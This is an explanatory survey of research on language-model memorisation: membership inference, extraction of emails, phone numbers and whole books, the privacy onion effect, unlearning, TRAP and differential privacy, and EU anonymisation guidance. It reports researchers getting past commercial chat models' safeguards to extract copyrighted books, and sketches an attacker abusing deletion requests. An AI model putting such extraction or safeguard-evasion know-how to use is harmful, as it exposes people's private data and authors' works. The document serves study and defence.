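Someone who generates several continuations of a leaked document still has to work out which, if any, is the real one. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership scores help. They had GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, generate 20 candidate continuations for each of 1,000 passages that appeared once in its training data.

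When the candidates were ranked by the model's probability, the exact continuation came first for 50.8% of the passages. Ranking by the best of ten membership scores raised this to 51.0%. None of the ten scores required training reference models, so the result does not apply directly to LiRA. The passages came from a benchmark that favours text that is fairly easy to extract, so 51% is not a typical success rate.

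Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the top candidate. The best score compares a continuation's likelihood after its true beginning with its likelihood without that beginning, much like the ratio Tiwari and colleagues use to discount common text. Its AUC for separating correct from incorrect candidates was 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the model's probability alone. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the incorrect candidates, it accepted about 41% of the correct ones. About 89% of the accepted candidates would then be real training text, up from 51% without the check.

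These AUCs are much higher than LiRA's, but the task is easier. The model generated the incorrect candidates itself, whereas LiRA has to distinguish training passages from equally natural text that the model wasn't trained on.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows that the average results of membership tests can be misleading. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, compares Wikipedia text about events before a model's training cut-off with text about later events. A classifier that used only the text, and not the model, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97. On a fairer benchmark, in which both groups come from the same collection, the text-only classifier's AUC was 0.646. Adding evidence from the model's outputs raised this by 0.009, which was not statistically significant.

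Maricato then tested Pythia models on 500 of their training documents, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Each model received the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. A document counted as leaking if the model reproduced the exact address or number in at least one continuation, but not after unrelated text.

| Model | Documents that leaked |
|---|---|
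| Pythia 410M | 5.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 8.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.6% |

For the largest model, the rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was code or similar material and 12.1% when it was prose. Email addresses leaked about twice as often as phone numbers. Removing near-duplicate documents before training made no measurable difference. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the reduced collection leaked data from 14.0% of the documents, though its training also covered the data about one and a half times instead of once.

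Leaks on this scale may have little effect on an attack's AUC. An attack that ranked 16.6% of the training documents above every unseen one and guessed at random about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.58.

Maricato concludes that each leak can be attributed to the specific document, but the test does not fully establish this. The unrelated text only rules out addresses that the model produces everywhere. The model could still have guessed an address from a name and a company in the preceding text, or learned it from other files by the same person. Running the test on similar documents from outside the training data would show how many addresses the model can guess. An address learned from another file is still a privacy problem for its owner, but it does not show that the model memorised this document.

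### Repetition, fine-tuning and small datasets

Extraction depends on a passage's probability, while membership inference depends on a ratio of probabilities, so a passage can score high on one and low on the other. The table uses invented losses, each summed over a 50-token continuation. The last column divides the continuation's probability under a model trained on the passage by its probability under a model not trained on it. This ratio is a simple stand-in for the LiRA score.

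| Passage | Loss without training on it | Loss after training on it | Chance of producing it per try | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual text, seen once | 110 | 101 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 8,000 |
| Unusual text, seen many times | 110 | 2 | 0.14 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| Common text | 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

The two signals give the same result for unusual text that the model has learned thoroughly. They differ for unusual text that it has barely learned, which may be recognisable but is not extractable. They also differ for common text, which the model can produce whether or not it trained on that copy. Near-duplicates cause the same kind of difference.

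Fine-tuned models often learn examples thoroughly, as in the table's second row. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and another 2,000 that contained phone numbers, some of which they repeated up to five times. They then gave the models the text before each number and took the most likely continuation.

| Share of numbers extracted | Email appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
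|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The models' confidence separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91, so an attacker could also tell fairly well which numbers were correct. The models may have seen some numbers more often than the table suggests, since the Enron emails are public and people repeat their phone numbers in email signatures. Even so, a third or more of the numbers were extracted after a single appearance in the fine-tuning data.

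A small dataset alone does not have this effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one pass on datasets of 50,000 to 10 million passages, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million passages and was below 0.7 for the smallest and largest datasets. A new model probably learns too little about any one passage from a single pass through 50,000. Dataset size matters more when training repeats the data. Over several passes, the AUC rose faster and higher for a model trained on about 524,000 passages than for one trained on 7 million. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the language and often makes several passes through a small dataset, so the low AUCs from one-pass pretraining do not show that a company can safely fine-tune a model on its customers' emails.

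## Removing the private records a model exposes most

In 2021, researchers using only prompts got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to output passages of its training text word for word, including people's contact details. Another team did the same with a commercial chat model in 2023. According to *TRAP*, which reviews this work, models fine-tuned on personal records leak them at even higher rates. The risk also varies from person to person. In a 2026 audit of medical imaging models, an attack that barely beat guessing on average could identify almost perfectly whether certain patients' records were in the training data. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

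Deleting the records a model exposes most and then retraining it can expose other records that were previously safer. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reports this result for image classifiers.

### Deleting the most exposed images

The researchers trained 200,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 images, and used LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to guess which images each network had trained on. An image's exposure is the share of networks for which the attack guessed correctly. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled, then trained new networks on the remaining 45,000 and attacked those.

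The table gives the share of training images that the attack correctly identified when it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data.

| Images attacked | Recognised |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the deletion | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

The deletion made the remaining images about six times easier to recognise. If these rates applied to the whole dataset, the attack would recognise about 750 images before the deletion and 270 after it. Only about 45 of the 750 were among the images that stayed, so total exposure fell far less than expected. If the images were people's records, the deletion would have made about 225 more of the remaining people identifiable.

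Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the effect. Chance variation in the scores did not cause it, because two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset did not cause it either, because deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before. The effect also persisted when they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, and when they deleted the exposed images 100 at a time and recalculated the scores after each round.

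### Why other images become exposed

An image's exposure depends on which similar images remain in the training data. Suppose one photograph shows a deer in deep snow, and a few others show animals in similar scenes. Networks trained with the photograph might give "deer" a probability of 0.95, and networks trained without it 0.85, because they can learn the answer from the similar pictures. The two groups are then hard to tell apart. If someone deletes the similar pictures, the probability from networks trained without the photograph might drop to 0.40, which makes it much easier to recognise a network that trained on the photograph.

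To test this explanation, Carlini and colleagues looked for the images that hide a particular target. For every other image in the dataset, they measured how well the attack worked on the target in networks that had not trained on that image. If the attack worked unusually well, the missing image probably hides the target. They then deleted the 25 images with the strongest effect and trained new networks.

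The next table gives the attack's advantage, which is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Targets | Advantage before | Advantage after deleting 25 chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images that the deletion of 5,000 had exposed most | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 10 random images | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 10 images that were initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the advantage on the first group to 0.80, so deleting 25 well-chosen images produced more than half of that rise. For one target, deleting 10 images raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. An image's near-duplicates protect it from the attack even more. For five images that had near-duplicates, deleting one or two of them raised the advantage by an average of 0.42.

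The rise of 0.22 in the first row is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose those targets for how much the earlier deletion had affected them. Most images that were safe at first stayed fairly safe, although the advantage on some reached 0.22. The experiments covered only small photographs, so we don't know how large the effect would be for medical records or text.

Adding unrelated outliers to the training set doesn't protect the remaining records. The researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, and the other 45,000 stayed just as exposed. This suggests that exposure doesn't depend on a limited capacity for exceptions that outliers could fill. Copying a vulnerable record doesn't help either if the copies are always included or left out together. The attacker then has to distinguish a model trained on two copies from one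 trained on none, which is easier than distinguishing one copy from none.

These results imply that a privacy audit's findings apply only to the current training data. A company may correctly tell a customer that an attack fails on their record, but this may stop being true once other customers withdraw their records, and those most at risk have the most reason to withdraw. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by asking the company to delete records that shield a chosen person's record from attack. The attacker would need to control enough similar records, and the company would have to retrain its model in response.

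### Finding the record behind a leak

A company could wait for a leak and trace it to its source instead of deleting records in advance. Liu and Yang (2024) studied influence functions for this purpose in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data via Adjusted Influence Functions* and found that existing versions kept returning the same kind of irrelevant text. A few tokens with very large gradients dominated the scores, even though retraining without the texts that contained them sometimes changed nothing.

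Their adjustment gives every token an equal say. It scales each token's gradient to length 1, adds up the results for the whole text and scales the sum to length 1 as well. The score is the product of this sum with the gradient on the leaked answer:

score(z) = g(leak) · u(Σⱼ u(gⱼ)), where u(v) = v / ‖v‖

Here gⱼ is the gradient on token j of training text z. If a text has three tokens with gradients of length 100, 1 and 1, the first would normally determine almost the whole score. After the adjustment, all three tokens contribute vectors of equal length.

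Liu and Yang tested this on invented people, so they knew where each fact came from. In the direct test, the training data included a short biography of each person, and the model answered questions about their date of birth, email address, phone number or home address. In the indirect test, a text might say that someone was born on a certain festival, and the model had to give the date. The table shows how often the top-ranked text was the right person's, counting only questions the model answered correctly.

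| Model | Direct, best earlier method | Direct, adjusted | Indirect, best earlier method | Indirect, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 737 million parameters | 17% | 88% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 22% | 96% | 17% | 50% |
| Qwen1.5, 464 million | 49% | 70% | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 26% | 79% | 10% | 13% |

The improvement in the direct test is large, but Liu and Yang acknowledge that a text search can also do well there, because the leaked answer appears word for word in the biography. Tracing is more useful in the indirect test, where a search for the answer would find nothing. Those results are harder to interpret, because when the researchers retrained models without individual texts, the expected text mattered most for a correct answer only about 13% of the time. Other texts had helped the model link festivals to dates. The "right" source in this test is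 therefore the text that states the private fact, which often isn't the one that most influenced the answer.

Finding that text still helps someone who wants to delete the fact. But the onion effect applies to this deletion too, and the model may have learned the same fact from other documents.

### What deleting a record should achieve

Researchers call the removal of data from a trained model "machine unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the term covers two goals. Untraining aims to make a model indistinguishable from one trained without certain examples. Unlearning aims to make it indistinguishable from one trained without any example of the behaviour or concept that those examples represent. Deleting a person's data at their request calls for untraining, while removing a model's knowledge of how to make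 a weapon calls for unlearning.

Untraining a record should remove most of the model's success on it if its memorisation score is high, but change little if the score is low. It can also harm predictions on other examples if the record strongly influenced them.

Untraining a document may not remove the information that someone wanted deleted. Suppose a phone number appears in five documents and its owner asks a company to delete one of them. Even if the company untrains that document perfectly, the model may still give out the number because it was also trained on the other four. To remove the number, the company would have to find all five documents or use a method that generalises from the one it has. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted examples. In other work they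 cite, models stopped producing a target sentence but still gave the same information in different words.

Untraining a record with a low score requires almost no change to the model, so a company might do nothing. The onion effect makes this risky if the record stays in the training data. If the company later deletes similar records and retrains, the new model could expose the person whose deletion request the company had treated as met. Deleting the record from the stored data as well as from the model avoids this.

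### Editing the weights

The methods above need a list of records to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text in general by editing the finished model. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Changing the parameters behind a skill that many examples share raises the loss on all of them, so the average loss rises sharply. A memorised passage also has directions of sharp curvature in parameter space, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when the loss is averaged over a large dataset.

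The edit applies to a few of the model's weight matrices. For each matrix W, the researchers ran a sample of about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations that entered W and the gradients that came back to it. From these they found the main patterns among the activations, vⱼ, and among the gradients, uᵢ. They then wrote the matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

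Each C is the weight of one component. The strengths of the component's two patterns are λᵢ and μⱼ, and their product estimates how sharply the average loss curves along that component. The edit keeps just enough of the components with the largest products to account for 60% of the total and deletes the rest.

Editing three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that it completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On memorised historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which learns from examples of text to forget, did almost as well on the training passages, but the model still completed 60% of the quotations.

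The edit also damaged other abilities. The edited model kept only 74% to 86% of its original performance on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics, though it kept 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. In one problem about flocks of sheep, it reasoned correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

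The loss of rare facts suggests that the edit might also remove personal details, which are usually rare, but Merullo and colleagues did not test it on personal records. They also checked only the model's most likely continuation, so repeated sampling might still produce some passages that the model did not reproduce in the test. The edit reduces memorised text overall, which could lower a company's general risk, but it does not guarantee that any particular person's details are removed.

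### Training against memorisation

*TRAP* tries to stop the memorisation from happening, without needing to know which parts of the text are private. As in its memorisation score, two models train on opposite halves of the data. One is the target and the other the reference, and for each token x the method compares them:

advantage = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

If both halves support a pattern, both models learn it and the advantage is close to zero. If only one record supports it, the target pulls ahead. The new training loss for the token is

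−log p_target(x) + w × max(0, advantage − c)

where c is a threshold, usually zero, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.60 and the reference gives it 0.58. The advantage is about 0.03, so the penalty is tiny. If the next token is a digit of someone's phone number, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, the advantage is 1.8. When w is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the training signal on every token above the threshold, so the model stops learning that token any better. When w is greater than 1, training pushes the token's probability back down.

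The researchers tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, using student essays that contained real names and contact details, and clinical cases to which they had added invented patient identifiers. For each model, they computed four memorisation scores and used the one that best separated private details in the training data from similar details outside it. The penalty removed most of the memorisation with little loss in task performance, and a stronger penalty reduced memorisation to about the level of an untrained model. Most standard remedies for overfitting hardly reduced it.

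Ordinary training did worst when a small group of unpredictable records was mixed with many easy ones. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples required the model to give a person's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. Developers normally stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. The easy examples kept that loss improving for several extra passes through the data, and the model saw the 20 numbers again in each pass. It memorised them almost perfectly while the average loss looked normal. The penalty reduced this memorisation almost to the untrained level.

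TRAP trains the released model on only half the data and leaves the reference model unprotected, so the developer must keep the reference model private. The method also assumes that each person's details are in only one half. If near-duplicates of a record are in both halves, both models can memorise it and the penalty may never apply. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it, and they offer no formal guarantee.

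### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a formal guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results of training. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S) + δ

This is the definition behind the limit on memorisation scores, with δ added as a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. To meet it in a neural network, developers usually shorten any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length at each training step, so that no single record can have a large effect. They then add random noise to the combined gradient to hide any effect that remains.

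The inequality limits every possible membership attack, including ones not yet invented. Let S be the set of models that lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the attacker says so wrongly one time in 10,000 and ε is 2.38, the chance of saying so correctly is at most e^2.38 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%, plus δ. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so if other people delete their records and the company retrains with the same ε, no further layer of records can become exposed beyond this limit.

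The formal definition of untraining uses the same kind of inequality but replaces M(D′) with a model retrained without the record. A model trained with differential privacy therefore already meets that definition for any single record, and the company doesn't need to change the model. The guarantee weakens when several records concern the same person. Triantafillou and colleagues note that when δ = 0, the simplest case, the standard limit for k records is kε. With an ε of 1 for each document, a person who appears in five documents has an ε of 5, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

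Protecting private records usually makes a model less accurate. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, and on CIFAR-10. The table includes one less demanding alternative, which penalises large parameters and randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

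| Training method | Accuracy, Purchase100 | Attack AUC, Purchase100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.573 | 87.9% | 0.603 |
| Penalty and random switching-off | 87.1% | 0.519 | 91.8% | 0.560 |
| Differential privacy | 61.2% | 0.504 | 59.6% | 0.500 |

The defence with an AUC of 0.519 seems to offer a much better trade-off, but that figure is an average from simple attacks based on the model's loss or confidence. Khalil and colleagues also found that examples far from the centre of their class remained exposed in models that did not overfit. A privacy defence most needs to protect the people behind those examples, and a low average AUC does not show that it does. In the *TRAP* experiment with 20 secret numbers, differential privacy also forced a choice between privacy and performance. A loose guarantee left the numbers exposed, while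 a strict one raised the model's loss to several times that of the unprotected model.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer who can show that a trained model is anonymous avoids many obligations. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained when a model qualifies as anonymous. The board said that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately.

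A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need more testing than one available only to a company's employees. The risk must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning each person whose data the developer used, so a low average, such as an attack AUC near 0.5, is not enough.

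The EDPB lists evidence that regulators can weigh, including how the developer selected the data, whether training used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference and extraction attacks. None of these is decisive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists that particular attack. If the developer's documentation does not convince the regulator, the regulator can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

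Under the opinion, regulators should also consider the latest official guidance on anonymisation, then from 2014. On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted a draft update, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026). Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (Inside Privacy, 2026). At the same meeting, the Board adopted guidelines on collecting web data for generative AI, as Malta's privacy regulator reported in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026).

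Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it with other information about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them from it. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis but are not automatically personal. An inference does not count if it comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour might guess that a man named Connor likes green, but the statement is not information about Connor.

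It can be hard to tell where an inference about a person came from, especially when an opaque automated process produced it. For such cases, the EDPB suggests that the developer compare two versions of the anonymised data, one produced from the full dataset and one from a copy without the person's records. An inference that works only with the first version relies on those records, while one that works equally well with both comes from information about other people. This comparison is very close to a memorisation score if model training replaces the anonymisation process.

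A per-record score could therefore serve as evidence, though it is stronger evidence against anonymity than for it. A high score shows that the model's behaviour depends on a person's record and could not come from general knowledge alone. The regulator would still have to ask whether anyone could realistically use that dependence to extract the record or to tell that it was in the training data.

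A low score can be misleading if the developer calculated it by leaving out only one document, because the model could still learn the same phone number from four others. The EDPB's comparison avoids this problem by leaving out all of the person's records at once. A developer could do the same by training models on random subsets of people rather than documents. This is realistic for a small classifier or a modest fine-tuning job, but not for a large language model trained from scratch. The score would also have to measure the right behaviour, since a classifier's accuracy on a label is little evidence of whether a language model would reveal an address.

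Because of the onion effect, the developer would also have to recalculate everyone's scores after deleting records and retraining.

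## Measuring how much of a book a language model has memorised

Copyright disputes usually concern particular works, but most research on memorisation reports averages over a whole training set, which can hide a book that a model has stored from beginning to end. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But Cooper and colleagues tested 200 of those books one at a time on 14 open models and found that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

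### A window that slides through the book

Extraction tests usually give the model 50 tokens of training text and check whether it produces the next 50 (about 37 words). Researchers and developers chose this length because coincidental matches become rarer with every extra token. If a model gives each token of the true continuation a probability of 0.9, it produces the first 10 tokens correctly 35% of the time but all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

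Cooper and colleagues ran this test across the whole of each book. They took the first 100 tokens, calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 when given the first 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so it gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap is useful because outsiders rarely know how a developer split a book for training, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

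A window counts as extracted if the model would produce its second half at least once in 1,000 tries on average. That requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. The result for the book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted 50-token continuation / all characters in the book

A higher cut-off counts only text that is easier to extract. Windows that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces with a probability of at least 25% still covered 54% of *1984*.

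Even when coverage is high, a reader could not use this method to get the book out of the model without already having a copy, because every window starts with 50 tokens of the true text.

### Differences between books and models

The table shows the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* in three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books for training.

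| Model | Book | At least 1 try in 100 | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size and were both trained on the *Harry Potter* book, but the later one has memorised far more of it, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Larger models memorise more on average, but a smaller model can memorise more of a particular book, as happens with *Sandman Slim* in the last column, though the amounts there are tiny.

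Most of the 200 books had coverage closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest coverage on more of the books than any other model, had coverage below 2% for most of them, though it exceeded 10% for many. These proportions do not describe Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues drew only 100 of the books at random. They chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers they expected models to have memorised and works by authors who were suing Meta.

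Longer prompts reveal more of the text a model has memorised, so the coverage figures in the table are minimums. Tests with prompts of up to 800 tokens showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but some long sections could not be extracted at any prompt length tested.

### Whole books from a few words

In a further experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of the *Harry Potter* book and let it continue from its own output, instead of supplying true text in each prompt. The model produced nearly the entire book, almost word for word. The procedure involved no random sampling, so the result was not due to chance. They had picked this book because the model had memorised all of it, so the experiment does not show how often the procedure would work on other books.

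Companies that sell access to a chat model add safeguards that an open model like this one lacks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models could still output long passages from books in August and September 2025. For each book, they gave the model a short piece of the opening and then asked only for more. They scored the output by how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

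| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Did the researchers have to overcome safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Overcoming its safeguards had also taken about 20 times as many attempts as overcoming Claude's.

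The *Harry Potter* book was an extreme case here too. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of two of them and of two public-domain books. Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised most of the books, so the models would probably reproduce less of a randomly chosen novel. The table also doesn't reliably show which company's model is safest, because each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models.

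The researchers told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the other systems.

### How high a probability shows memorisation

Statistics are needed to tell whether a model has memorised a passage that it would produce only once in a thousand tries, or once in a billion, but not when it can recite a book from the first line. The sliding-window study used a deliberately cautious cut-off of one in 1,000, which the researchers checked against text that the models could not have memorised from Books3.

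One check used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It passed the cut-off in only four short passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Another check ran Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest probability among about 62,000 windows was around 10⁻¹⁶. The cut-off was therefore far higher than necessary, and the study must have missed a lot of memorised text.

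In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues turned such checks into a formal test, which they call a matched comparison. It starts with candidates, which are passages that were or may have been in the training data. The researcher then collects controls, which are passages that the model cannot have seen, for example because they were written after its training ended. The controls must resemble the candidates in source, format and length, and have no near-duplicates in the training data. The researcher scores both groups in the same way, usually by the probability that the model produces the second half of a passage when given the first. The controls' scores show how well the model predicts this kind of text without having memorised it.

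Each candidate then gets a value based on its rank among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. With 99 controls, the bottom of the fraction is 100. If no control scores as high as the candidate, p is 0.01. If four do, p is 0.05, and if 30 do, it is 0.31.

Before looking at any scores, the researcher decides how often the test may wrongly flag an unseen passage. For a 5% rate with 99 controls, the test counts a candidate as memorised only if it scores above the fifth-highest control. An unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top five only 5% of the time. With 99 controls, the test cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

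A candidate below the threshold may still be memorised. The guarantee on false alarms covers only one candidate at a time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a search through 1,000 unseen passages would flag about 50 of them, so one flag from a long search is weak evidence of memorisation.

The comparison also guards against prompts that can make a model output almost anything. One published method searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to output the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The method worked just as well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Success with this method therefore does not show that the model memorised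 Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Some studies count matches much shorter than 50 tokens. To test the effect of this, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 10 or 50 tokens.

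| Length of match | Training passages matched | False-alarm rate from unseen passages | False alarms as a share of apparent extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At ten tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives, though the comparison cannot identify which ones. The 5% false-positive estimate for the longer matches is too high, because it comes from a single matching control that turned out to contain text from the training data.

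Testing with 10-token continuations finds less memorisation than testing with 50-token ones, although it appears to find ten times as much. When the researchers used exact probabilities and held the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, they could show memorisation for 1.06% of the training passages with 10-token continuations and 2.64% with 50-token ones. A capable model can often predict ten tokens with near certainty without having memorised them, so a 10-token candidate needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token candidate needed only about nine in a million.

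### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A test for a single book needs a different kind of control. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author, published after training ended. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They set the threshold for each earlier book at the highest score of any window in the later one.

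The later books sometimes quote older texts that the model has memorised. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". The researchers removed the windows containing such quotations after confirming on the web that the text was older. Any quotations they missed would raise the threshold and make the test stricter.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even a probability of 10⁻²⁷ for 50 tokens means an average of about 0.29 per token. The model gave every window of the matching unseen book a probability below the threshold, so a probability above it for a window of the older book is evidence of memorisation.

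| Book | Coverage above its own threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed, which is effectively no evidence of memorisation.

Each threshold is the highest score in one other book, so it lacks the guaranteed false-alarm rate of the ranking test. A different control book might have reached a higher score. The unseen novel in the earlier study reached about 10⁻¹⁶, although with longer prompts, which make text easier to predict. The last column allows for this kind of error, and most of the coverage remains.

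Text just above these thresholds is memorised but, for practical purposes, impossible to sample. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of producing the passage once takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At 1,000 tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. At a probability of 10⁻²⁷, it would take a million times longer. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, this applies to 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with the 68.5% that is memorised.

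The smaller figure is the relevant one for judging what a model will reveal, while the larger one matters more for arguing that the model itself contains the book, a legal question that the next section covers.

### Counting near misses

All these figures count only exact matches, so they miss copies that differ slightly from the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect for a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation with a probability of 0.143, or about one try in seven. Its most likely continuation, at 0.148, is slightly different, and another close version has a probability of 0.067. Together the three have a probability of 0.358, so the model produces this passage, or something very near it, in more than one try in three.

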